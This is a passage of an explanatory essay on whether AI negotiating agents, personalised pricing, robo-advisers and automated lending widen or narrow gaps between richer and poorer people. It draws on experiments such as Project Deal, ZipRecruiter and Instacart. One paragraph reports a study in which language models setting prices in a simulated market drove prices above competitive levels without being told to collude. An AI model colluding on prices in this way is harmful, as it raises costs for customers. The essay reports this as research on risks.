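In Liang and Xu's experiment, the more capable model won reliably only against a model from the same company. When the three companies' best models faced one another, Google's Gemini-3-Pro got the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got more than GPT-5.2 as a buyer (60% against 55%) but much less as a seller (27% against 43%). Someone who chose Qwen3-Max because it buys well would therefore get a worse deal when using it to sell a car, and could not have predicted this from subscription prices or general test scores.

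Knowing more than the other side doesn't guarantee a better deal either. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models bargained under different levels of information. When the seller was the informed party, the buyer captured more than half of the surplus with all five models, although game theory predicts that the better-informed side will do better. The buyer's lead over the seller was 41 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19 points for GPT-5.5. A dealer who knows a car's faults might gain less from that knowledge through an agent than in person, at least until developers train agents to make better use of it.

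A weak agent may also fail to close a deal that would have benefited both sides. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 closed 97% to 99% of its deals however much the buyer valued the item. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was buying, it closed only 80% of deals for buyers in the second-lowest fifth by valuation and 90% for those in the highest. If poorer people tend to have lower price limits because they can't pay as much, a weak agent might lose more deals for them than for richer people. However, the experiment varied only the buyers' limits, not their wealth.

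The worst failure is to accept a deal that loses money. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject such contracts. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the oldest tier still accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, the middle tier did so 0.6% of the time, and the top tier never did. Nearly all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that did not reason step by step before answering. Upgrading from the oldest to the middle tier prevented almost all of these losses. Upgrading again to the top tier added hardly any protection, and its advantage was a larger share of the surplus.

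### What people tell their agents

Two people with the same model can get different results because they give it different instructions. The economists Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Each participant wrote instructions for two agents, one selling a used Toyota Camry and one buying it. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants' bonuses depended only on how much surplus their agents won, so everyone had the same goal. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. For comparison, people bargained directly with one another over the same car.

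The agents' results varied at least as much as those in human bargaining, where an even split was the most common outcome. According to Bronevetsky (2026), who organised a talk by Imas on the experiment, 73% of the variation in the agents' results depended on who had written the instructions. Imas and colleagues attribute about 17% of the variation to the writers' measured characteristics, including gender and personality, and 63% to differences in the instructions' text. These figures overlap, since someone's personality can affect what they write. The agents had no information about the writers beyond the instructions.

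Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what you want. Differences in this skill would remain even if everyone had the best model. They wouldn't necessarily favour the people who do well now, since the difference between men and women in the experiment was the reverse of the one in human bargaining. The stakes were too low to show how hard people would try with their own money, as an even split in both roles earned a bonus of $2.

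Project Deal found a different pattern. Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard, including one who asked his to "lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on selling prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either. The choice of model clearly mattered in Project Deal, whereas Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference to their results.

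The way people gave instructions may explain much of this. Participants in the car experiment had to write a complete strategy, and poor writers got no help. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed participants and the researchers turned their answers into instructions, which probably evened out differences in skill. If so, agents that interview their users could reduce the gap in machine fluency.

The two experiments also measured different things. Anthropic tested only the effect of aggressive instructions, while Imas and colleagues looked at everything a person wrote, and instructions can matter even if aggression doesn't. MIT Sloan describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for over 180,000 negotiations between agents. The best approaches followed some classic principles of human negotiation, and Liang and Xu note that a warm tone helped, so telling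 an agent to be ruthless may be a mistake.

### Patience as an instruction

Patience is one instruction with a large measured effect. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, δ, which sets how much a profit is worth after a delay. If the agent makes a profit of π in round τ, it counts the profit as

*U* = δ^(τ−1) × π

A patient agent with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 values a $100 profit in the third round at $81 (0.9² × 100). An impatient agent with δ = 0.4 values it at $16, so it should accept a worse offer to finish sooner. Both agents were given both discount factors.

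When the buyer's patience (δ) was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers won 71% of the surplus. When these values were reversed, buyers won 40%. Theory predicts 91% and about 13%, so the agents split the surplus more evenly than predicted. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But the four factors in that calculation explain only 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. The calculation also leaves out which company made the model.

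This matters for distribution because richer people can usually wait longer for a good deal. Someone selling a car can hold out for weeks if they have savings, but not if they need the money for Friday's rent. An agent partly separates bargaining style from the user's circumstances, because the person with rent to pay can tell their agent to act as patiently as anyone else's, at no cost. Agents could well have an equalising effect in this way, although no experiment has tested it with people who are short of money.

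There are two obstacles to getting a better deal by adjusting an agent's patience. First, choosing the right level takes some skill. When users lost little by waiting, sellers did best with an agent as patient as they were, but five of the nine models did better as buyers when they acted less patient than their user. Second, Liang and Xu told each agent how patient the other was, whereas a real counterparty would have to guess, and might infer a seller's impatience from repeated requests for payment by Friday.

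### When someone else's good agent helps

People don't always lose out when the other side has a better agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. They exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could leave both sides better off. Everyone had access to the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game it recommended moves, in another it commented on the player's own plan, and in a third it could make the move for the player.

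Groups that could delegate moves achieved about 62% of the highest possible gain, compared with 54% for groups without AI. Recommendations and comments brought little improvement. In the delegation game, even players who never used the agent to make an offer gained 22% more than players in groups without AI. The agents proposed trades that were larger and better for the people receiving the offers. Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so both are only suggestive.

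When a deal has several negotiable terms, such as a rental contract with flexible dates, a strong agent can find a trade nobody had thought of that benefits both sides. Haggling over a price only moves money from one side to the other. Strong agents should therefore do the most harm to people without them when only the price is negotiable, and the least in deals with several terms.

The experiment also found that people with equal access to an agent can get unequal results because they use its help differently. Asked which form of help they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked recommendations and 19% picked delegation. Players sent recommended offers unchanged about 71% of the time. Someone who edits a good agent's offers may do no better than someone without an agent.

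### Do richer people have the better agents?

The experiments can't answer this question, because Project Deal assigned its models by lottery and the agents in most of the other experiments didn't act for real people. Sharp and colleagues' three dimensions of availability, quality and quantity offer a way to break the question down, since money could buy an advantage in each.

An agent can be affordable and on sale in someone's country but still be useless to them because it doesn't support their language well or they don't know how to set it up. A working agent also needs connections to shops, payment systems and databases, so access to a chatbot isn't enough. Sharp and colleagues expect the skill barrier to shrink as people give instructions in ordinary language. They cite ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries, which far exceeded that of earlier, more technical AI tools.

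The main reason to expect a gap in quality is how companies price their models. More capable models usually cost more to use, and companies can earn more by reserving better planning, greater reliability or extra tools for a premium tier. A fixed fee would also favor people who spend more. Suppose a premium agent costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, and gets prices 2% lower than a free agent's, roughly the difference that Zhu and colleagues measured for buyers. A household would recover the fee only if it used the agent for at least $12,000 of negotiable purchases a year. A household with $40,000 of such purchases would gain $560 a year after the fee, while one with $4,000 would lose $160. The poorer household would therefore be better off not subscribing, but would still pay 2% more for its purchases.

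That example is hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on the gap between premium and free agents. If the premium agent saved 12%, as Opus did for buyers in Project Deal, a household would cover the fee by spending $2,000 a year. If the premium agent saved only half a percent more than a free one, the household would need to spend $48,000 a year.

Having more agents could add to the advantage, since someone who can pay for 50 can approach 50 sellers at once and take the best offer. Sharp and colleagues note that several modest agents can sometimes outperform one strong agent, which might help people who can't afford the best model. The benefit of adding agents falls quickly when they are all alike.

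The main argument against a lasting gap is that models keep getting cheaper, so a free agent may soon be good enough. That seems right for many purposes. An agent either succeeds or fails at tasks like finding the cheapest listing or rejecting a loss-making contract, so a premium agent has little to add once a free one does them reliably. Liang and Xu's results on loss-making contracts support this, as the middle tier was already almost as safe as the top one.

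In bargaining, unlike in search and comparison, the result depends on the other side's agent. GPT-5-mini almost never made disastrous deals, but it won a smaller share of the surplus than GPT-5.2. If next year's free agent is as good as this year's premium one, its user gains nothing against a counterparty who has also upgraded. Falling prices would therefore close the gap in search and comparison sooner than in negotiation, unless extra capability eventually stops mattering in simple deals. Most shopping still happens at fixed prices, where the "good enough" argument is strongest.

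Free agents may also be biased toward sellers, since their operators are more likely to depend on sellers' commissions. Poorer users might then face this bias even if the free and premium versions used the same model. Sharp and colleagues add that people with fewer alternatives are likely to rely more heavily on their agents. A rich person can also ask an accountant or a lawyer, so an agent's mistake may harm them less.

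Other effects work in the opposite direction. People who have never had a human expert negotiate for them could gain more from a free agent of moderate quality than people who have had that help gain from a premium agent. Richer users' larger budgets could also cancel part of the advantage they get from a better model.

Sharp and colleagues propose measuring how many people use agents at each income level and how much better premium agents perform than free ones on the same tasks, which would help answer this question. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the gap in savings between income groups. If 60% of the richest tenth of households and 20% of the poorest tenth had agents that saved an extra 2%, the richest tenth would save an extra 1.2% on average and the poorest tenth 0.4%. This gap of 0.8 percentage points would disappear if either access or performance were equal.

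## Who gained and who lost from earlier pricing algorithms?

In the few cases that researchers have measured, sellers gained and customers as a group lost. But many customers gained too, and the losers tended to be those who could most easily pay. In two studies of personalised pricing, more than 60% of customers would pay less than under a single price, but the rest would pay so much more that customers as a group would be worse off. Poor customers can pay more than others if they have fewer alternatives. Pricing software can also weaken competition between sellers, which raises prices for rich and poor alike.

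### Two buyers and one seller

Suppose a company sells an online course that costs it $20 per student. A poorer buyer would pay up to $40. A richer buyer would pay up to $100, but the company knows only that this buyer's limit is either $80 or $100, with equal odds. If it has to charge everyone the same price, its best choice is $80, for a profit of $60. A price of $40 would attract both buyers but bring a profit of only $40. A price of $100 would bring a profit of either $80 or nothing, or $40 on average. So the poorer buyer goes without the course, despite being willing to pay twice what it costs to supply.

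If the company then buys data that show roughly what each person would pay, it might charge the richer buyer $95 and the poorer buyer $35, leaving a little room for error.

| | One price of $80 | Personal prices of $95 and $35 |
|---|---|---|
| Richer buyer's gain | $20 | $5 |
| Poorer buyer's gain | $0 | $5 |
| Company's profit | $60 | $90 |
| Total | $80 | $100 |

The personal prices are progressive, since the richer buyer loses $15 and the poorer buyer gains $5. They also halve the buyers' combined gain, from $20 to $10, and raise the company's profit by $30. Of that $30, $20 comes from a sale that would not otherwise have happened and $10 from the buyers. With perfect data, the company could charge $100 and $40 and keep the whole $100 gain from the two sales.

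The poorer buyer gains only because the single price was too high for them. If the company had been charging everyone $35, personal prices would have cost the richer buyer $60 without helping the poorer one.

### Personal prices at ZipRecruiter

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) provides the best evidence from a real company. It reports two pricing experiments run with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. The customers were small firms, so the results are about larger and smaller businesses rather than richer and poorer households.

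In the first experiment, in September 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of the 7,867 firms that reached its payment page one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. It normally charged $99. Doubling that price reduced the number of buyers by only about a quarter, so the company had been charging far less than it could. Dubé and Misra then estimated how each firm's response to price varied with what it had told the site when registering, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered staff. They used these estimates to calculate the most profitable single price and the most profitable price for each firm.

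| | Monthly price | Share of firms buying | Revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual price | $99 | 25% | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 |
| Personal prices | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |
| Personal prices, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 |

The median personal price would be $277, and 63% of the firms would be charged less than the single price of $327. But the firms' combined consumer surplus would be 25% lower than with the single price, because a minority would face much higher prices. This estimate is uncertain because about a quarter of the personal prices were above $399, the highest price tested in the experiment.

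ZipRecruiter's managers would not charge more than $499. With that cap, the loss of customer surplus fell from 25% to 2%, while the company kept about 40% of the extra revenue from personal prices. Most of the harm therefore came from a few very high prices.

The second experiment tested the predictions on 5,315 new firms. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at a price of $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with capped personal prices, all close to the predictions. Revenue was 10% higher with personal prices than at $249, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

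Whether customers as a whole are better off depends on how much weight the smaller gains receive. Dubé and Misra compare three averages from the same family:

*S* = ((1/*N*) × Σ *V*ᵢʳ)^(1/*r*)

Here *V*ᵢ is the surplus of customer *i* and *N* is the number of customers. When *r* = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *r* give more weight to customers who gain little, and as *r* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric average. If two customers gain $20 and $5, their ordinary average is $12.50 and their geometric average is $10. If they each gained $11 instead, both averages would be $11, so equal gains are worse by the ordinary average but better by the geometric one.

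Compared with the best single price, uncapped personal prices reduced the ordinary average by 25%, raised the geometric average by 1% and raised the average for *r* = −1 by 39%. Someone who cares enough about inequality could therefore prefer personal prices. But a customer who gains little from a service isn't necessarily poor, though in this case the firms willing to pay more were typically larger, with about 20 employees compared with about 10 for the others.

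All these comparisons use $327 as the baseline, a price ZipRecruiter had never charged. Every personal price was above the $99 that firms had been paying, so none of them gained compared with the old price. Dubé and Misra defend their baseline by arguing that ZipRecruiter would eventually have learned that it could charge more, which is reasonable for the long run. But the most lasting effect of the first experiment was a price increase for everyone. A month later, the company raised its standard price to $249 and kept it there for at least five years.

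A simulation of ride-hailing produced a similar split between winners and losers. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published by Microeconomic Insights, reports that prices based on each rider's sensitivity to cost and waiting would raise the platform's profits by about 8% and drivers' by 13%, compared with uniform pricing. Riders' total surplus would fall by 2% to 3%, but 62.5% of riders would be better off. The losers would be riders willing to pay more for a shorter wait, many of whom are presumably well off. If prices reflected only riders' attitudes to waiting, their total surplus would not change, so the harm to riders depends on what the platform knows about them.

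### What uniform prices do to poorer areas

Charging everyone the same price also has distributional effects. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that most American food, drugstore and general merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though local incomes and competition vary widely. If each store charged its most profitable price instead, prices would tend to be lower in poor areas and higher in rich ones. Uniform pricing may therefore raise the prices poorer households pay relative to those richer households pay, and an algorithm that set prices store by store could reverse this effect.

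This is because poorer households tend to be more sensitive to price, so a shop that raises its prices loses more customers in a poor area than in a rich one. *Pricing Inequality* (Mongey and Waugh, 2025) cites evidence that poorer households are more price-sensitive and that they tend to buy cheaper varieties of the same good.

But poorer areas also have less competition. *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?* (Kim and Navarrete, 2026) shows that fewer chains serve poorer American metropolitan areas and that those chains offer less variety. Comparing prices only within a chain therefore understates how much more expensive poorer areas are. An earlier paper, *Geospatial Heterogeneity in Inflation* (Kim and Navarrete, 2025), found that food prices rose 0.46 percentage points a year faster in poorer metropolitan areas than in richer ones between 2006 and 2020. It links this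 to the smaller number of retailers, not to pricing algorithms. An algorithm that set prices store by store could lower them in a poor area because customers are sensitive to price, or raise them because customers have few other shops.

### When the poor pay more

In the example of the online course, suppose the person willing to pay $100 is a poorer buyer in a remote town with no other course available. The person willing to pay only $40 is a richer buyer in a city, where a rival offers the same course for $40. The company makes the same calculation as before, but now the poorer buyer pays $95 and the richer one $35. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, likewise note that the group willing to pay more in their theoretical model may be rich or may have worse alternatives.

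In *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) describes a 2012 case in which an American online store charged rural customers more than customers in large cities. The rural customers might have had to travel for hours to reach a competing shop. Because rural Americans are poorer on average, poorer people tended to pay more, probably without the store intending it. He had already warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) that many small decisions of this kind can add up if the same groups consistently pay more.

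Pricing by location can affect ethnic groups differently even when richer areas pay more overall. In the summer of 2015, Larson, Mattu and Angwin, in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, collected the prices that the Princeton Review, a test preparation company, quoted for online tutoring in every US ZIP code. Its most expensive package cost between $6,600 and $8,400. The pricing was progressive in the sense that people in areas with a median household income above about $74,000 were twice as likely as others to face one of the higher prices.

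Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live in an area with a higher price. Wealth doesn't explain this, because the ratio was 2.2 in areas with incomes below the national median and 1.4 in richer areas. The company attributed its prices to local costs and competition, and called any difference in impact incidental. The analysis used quoted prices and area demographics, so it doesn't show how many customers in each group paid more. But it does show that a pricing scheme can charge rich areas more on average and still charge some poor areas high prices.

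Using purchase records, Pytka (2024), in *Shopping Frictions*, found that high earners pay on average 1.5% to 7% more than lower earners for the same or similar goods. When American households received stimulus payments in 2008, between 8% and 22% of the resulting increase in spending went on higher prices rather than on more or different goods. People with more money seem to shop around less, which gives a seller with good data a reason to charge them more. Lack of time could still make some poorer people pay more, since someone with two jobs has few hours left to compare prices.

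Weaker credit is another possible disadvantage. Someone who can't borrow cheaply may have to pay for a fridge in instalments, and has fewer sellers to choose from. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) examined companies that sell software for surveillance pricing, and found that their clients included marketplaces offering lease-to-own deals to people who may struggle to get credit. So there is some evidence that firms in this market buy pricing tools, but not of how they use them.

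### What the tools can do, and what they have done

The FTC study is based on documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that together had at least 250 clients. Their tools could set prices, sort customers into groups or change the order of search results. A pharmacy, for example, could withhold a discount from regular customers who would buy anyway, and a shop could show more expensive thermometers to new parents. These are possible uses, and FTC staff had not established how the software affected the prices people pay.

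Several of the companies claimed that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, and several claimed margin increases of 1% to 4%. These are sales claims, and they don't necessarily mean that customers paid more, because the tools can also raise revenue by increasing sales volume and margins by cutting costs.

When the findings came out, FTC chair Lina Khan said in a press release that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. That goes further than her staff's document, which describes mostly hypothetical cases. Commissioner Ferguson dissented from the publication, which he considered rushed, and noted that the effects on prices were still unknown. The Trump administration later shelved the inquiry, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), so it didn't settle the matter.

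### Instacart's random prices

*Same Cart, Different Price* mainly covers the Instacart test mentioned earlier, which the think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. Groups of volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their baskets at the same time, then sent in screenshots of the prices. The researchers tested five shops and could use data from 193 of the 437 participants.

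Almost three quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The total for an identical basket varied by about 7%. In Seattle, for example, some people saw a total of $114.34 and others $123.93.

These differences showed no sign of tracking income. The researchers compared richer and poorer shoppers, then tested whether income, age, race and gender together could explain the prices. The differences between groups were small and not statistically significant, which fits Instacart's explanation that the prices were random. However, with only 193 shoppers, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a percent between rich and poor.

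Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of a $17,424 grocery bill. Instacart calls this figure completely wrong. The estimate would be right only for a household that always saw prices at the top of the range instead of the bottom. If a household spent about $335 a week and chance put each bill $12 above or below average, the differences would mostly cancel over a year, leaving its total about $90 above or below average.

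Random prices can still cause lasting losses if people stay in the same group. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone within a group saw the same price for every item. A household that stayed in the most expensive group for a year would pay more than other households every week, even if it was assigned to that group at random. A test on a single day can't show how long the groups last, though Instacart describes its pricing tests as short-term.

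The tests may also have shifted money from shoppers to firms. Their purpose was to find out how shoppers respond to different prices, and a retailer can use that knowledge to raise prices on products people will buy anyway. Instacart advertised that its pricing software could increase a shop's sales by 1% to 3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Instacart says the tests also show retailers where to cut prices. No public data show whether retailers raised or cut prices more often.

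Instacart's patents suggest that it could have used data on shoppers' income. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two of the investigators, lists age, household size, income and purchase history among the data described in patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary. Instacart told Gardner and Gedye that the patents use broad language to keep options open. It also said that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. Two shoppers might therefore pay different amounts because of their data even if the listed prices were random. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company stopped the price tests on 22 December 2025.

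### Higher prices for everyone

Pricing software can also raise prices without any data about customers, by making it pointless for competitors to undercut one another. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre and so earns €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts all the drivers, it earns €160 an hour until the other matches the cut. After that, each earns €80 an hour, €20 less than at the start.

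If the rival takes a day to react, the first station gains €1,440 from the cut, enough to make up for three days of lower earnings. If the rival's software reacts within five minutes, the first station gains only €5, which 15 minutes of lower earnings cancel out. Neither station then has much reason to cut its price, even though their owners have made no agreement.

Evidence from Germany fits this explanation. Pricing software became widely available to petrol stations there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that margins rose at stations that adopted it, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. The researchers had to infer adoption from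 sudden changes in how stations set prices, which is the study's main weakness.

The evidence on rents is harder to interpret. The US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data and used its recommendations to avoid competing with one another. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in good times and lowered them more in bad times. A well-informed landlord would do this without coordination, but the paper also found signs of coordination between landlords who used the software.

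Language models can also set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), where models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of the models' instructions affected how high the prices went. The experiment shows a possible risk but doesn't measure its size, because real markets have more sellers and newer models may behave differently.

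A price increase that is the same for everyone is regressive. Personalized prices at least tend to be higher for people who are willing to pay more, but poorer customers get nothing in return when weaker competition raises prices.

### How AI agents could change the outcome

Sellers ran all these algorithms, and the customers had no software of their own. An AI agent acting for the buyer could make some kinds of personalised pricing much harder. ZipRecruiter's customers could in principle have lied about their firms to get a lower price. Dubé and Misra thought this unlikely for three reasons: the prices weren't public, false answers would bring less suitable job applicants, and nobody could work out which combination of 133 variables led to a low price. An agent could register hundreds of times with different answers until it found a combination that did. Someone buying headphones, unlike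 a ZipRecruiter customer, would get the same product even after giving false answers.

An agent may give away information that its user would have kept private. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, the way an agent shopped was enough to estimate how much its user would pay. Hiding only some of this information may not help users as a group. Dubé and Misra simulated prices using different subsets of the customer data. Customers' total surplus was always lower than with a single price, and with some subsets it was even lower than with all the data.

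Agents could also change who shops around. If checking a distant seller takes no effort, rural customers no longer depend on the nearest shop and rich customers no longer pay extra for not bothering to compare, so both price differences should shrink. But if richer people get good agents first, sellers may learn that anyone shopping without one is unlikely to compare prices, and charge them more. The people paying extra for not shopping around would then be poorer than those who pay extra today. This is conjecture, since no study has compared the prices sellers offer to shoppers with and without agents.

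The effect on competition is just as uncertain. In the petrol example, a 2-cent cut attracts all the drivers only if they notice it. Agents that check every price would make such cuts more rewarding, but the rival's software could still match each cut within minutes.

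## Did automated financial advice and lending narrow or widen gaps?

Automated financial advice and lending narrowed some gaps and widened others. Automated investment advice reached people with modest savings who previously couldn't get professional management, but it didn't reach the poorest. One large adviser also made money from its clients through a rule that few would have noticed. In US mortgage lending, Black and Latino borrowers paid slightly more than equally risky white borrowers, and the gap at online lenders was smaller only for some types of loan.

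Automated advice is a closer precedent for AI agents than pricing software is, because the software works for the customer, at least nominally.

### How a robo-adviser works

A robo-adviser is a service that chooses and manages investments by algorithm. Wealthfront, the largest independent one in the US in 2015, asked customers about their age, income, savings and likely reaction to various investment decisions, then used the answers to assign each customer one of 20 risk scores. Each score corresponded to a fixed mix of ten funds, covering stocks, bonds, property and commodities, so customers with the same score got the same portfolio. A language model's financial advice, by contrast, can vary with gender or caste.

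The software then keeps the mix steady. Suppose a customer invests $10,000, with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds. If stocks rise by 20% and bond prices don't change, the account holds $7,200 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds, so stocks make up about 64%. The software sells $480 of stocks and buys bonds with the money, which restores the original split.

Most robo-advisers charge a percentage of the account balance. Wealthfront charged 0.25% a year, or $50 on $20,000, and nothing on accounts below $10,000. Betterment charged a flat $3 a month on accounts below $10,000 unless the customer set up automatic deposits of $100 a month. On a $500 account, the flat fee came to 7.2% a year.

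Many advisers also require a minimum balance, which can exclude people altogether. Wealthfront's was $5,000, and 37% of Americans had less than that in savings and investments combined.

### Who joined when the minimum fell

On 7 July 2015, Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its account minimum from $5,000 to $500. In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) used the company's records of 9,702 customers to find out who joined as a result. They sorted customers by how their liquid assets ranked among those of American households, and defined the middle group as the second and third fifths, who had between $1,000 and $42,000.

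The middle group's share of new customers was roughly double its share of existing ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. The number of richer customers didn't fall, so the newcomers didn't replace them. There is good evidence that the minimum had been the obstacle. Before the cut, more than half of the middle group's customers had opened their accounts with exactly $5,000. Afterwards, most new customers from this group started with less.

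The poorest fifth, who had less than $1,000 in liquid assets, didn't join in noticeable numbers. Even $500 was more than half of what they had, and many of them are probably right to keep the money for emergencies. The lower minimum therefore narrowed the gap in access between the middle and the top, but left the bottom further behind the middle.

Reher and Sokolinski estimated what the new customers gained by comparing 1,913 self-managed portfolios with the ones Wealthfront would have given the same people. The automated portfolios spread risk better and had an expected return about 2 percentage points higher, which is $60 a year on $3,000. In the researchers' model of lifetime saving, access was worth as much to new customers as a 0.8% increase in lifetime consumption. The gain was 1.7% for people over 55 and 0.6% for those under 35, many of whom would have eventually saved $5,000 anyway.

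These gains were calculated from expected returns, not from observed changes in customers' wealth. Reuter (2022), in *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"*, praised an earlier version of the study but warned about extrapolating from customers who had chosen to join to everyone who might be offered the service. Reher and Sokolinski accept that their investors were probably more sophisticated than average. They argue that less sophisticated people would gain more from joining but would be less likely to join.

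### Better portfolios for some, more trading for others

A second study shows that the same tool can help some customers while mainly earning the brokerage commission from others. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) examined a free tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. The tool took the stocks a client already held, added up to 15 others, and calculated a mix with the best expected return for its risk. The client could then make all the necessary trades with one click.

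The people who used the tool already had more money. Among clients who traded at least once, about 11,000 used it and 254,000 didn't. The median user had 313,000 rupees with the brokerage, more than four times as much as the median non-user. The two groups were similar in age and sex.

Among users, the benefits went to those with the least diversified portfolios. People who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile. Across all users, returns relative to the market were half a percentage point higher in the month after using the tool than in the month before, and the improvement was concentrated among people who had held few stocks.

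Users who already held more than ten stocks saw no significant change in returns, but they traded more and paid the brokerage more in fees, although the tool itself was free. Average fees across all users rose by 155 rupees a month, or about 15%.

People may start using such a tool just when they were about to change their investments anyway. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. Returns relative to the market improved by 3.1 percentage points more for those who used the tool. That is six times the earlier estimate, which suggests that one month of returns is too noisy to give a reliable figure. The comparison also leaves out clients who answered but declined to use the tool, so the two groups may still have differed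 in their interest in investing.

In the 2019 published version, D'Acunto and colleagues again report better returns for undiversified investors and more trading by diversified ones. This is encouraging for people who invest badly on their own. But undiversified investors aren't necessarily poor, and everyone in the study had a brokerage account.

### A fee hidden in a cash holding

Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage, launched a robo-adviser in early 2015 that charged no advisory fee and kept part of every client's portfolio in cash. According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) press release, *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid to clients.

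Suppose a client has $20,000 and the software holds 10% of it, or $2,000, in cash. If the bank lends the cash at 2.5% and pays the client 0.5%, it keeps $40 a year, or 0.2% of the account. That is almost as much as Wealthfront's visible fee of $50. These percentages are invented for illustration, but the SEC described this mechanism.

The client can lose more than the firm gains. If the $2,000 would have earned 5% in the portfolio's other funds, the client loses $90 a year while Schwab gains $40. Holding some cash isn't necessarily a mistake, because it protects investors when markets fall. But according to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions these clients would make less money while taking the same amount of risk.

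The SEC objected to Schwab's disclosures. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios, and it advertised the service as having no hidden fees. The SEC's head of enforcement said the real basis was how much money the company wanted to make. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to clients, without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was repayment of profits with interest, and $135 million was a penalty.

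Clients had claimed a much larger loss in a class action, which alleged that the cash had cost them as much as $500 million in missed gains (InvestmentNews, *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*). A judge dismissed the case because the law barred the court from hearing it, so the figure remains an allegation. In later material about the service, Charles Schwab tells customers that it earns income from the cash, which lowers performance under certain market conditions.

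Comparing clients with one another would not have exposed this transfer, because they all held cash, and comparing advisory fees would have made Schwab look cheaper than Wealthfront. Clients at every level of wealth lost money to Schwab. Poorer clients could have lost a larger share of their savings if Schwab put them in more cautious portfolios with more cash. This last point is conjecture, although Wealthfront did give less wealthy customers more cautious portfolios.

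The operator of a free AI shopping agent could likewise earn a little on every order by setting a default, such as the delivery company or payment method.

### A few basis points on a mortgage

Small differences in loan interest rates add up to large sums. On a $300,000 mortgage, an extra 8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) cost about $240 in the first year. Few borrowers would notice, since they see only their own offer.

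It is hard to show that such a gap doesn't simply reflect risk. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) addressed this by studying American mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee against default. The fee for the guarantee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. If two borrowers match on both, the guarantee costs the same, so the risk of default gives the lender no reason to charge one of them more.

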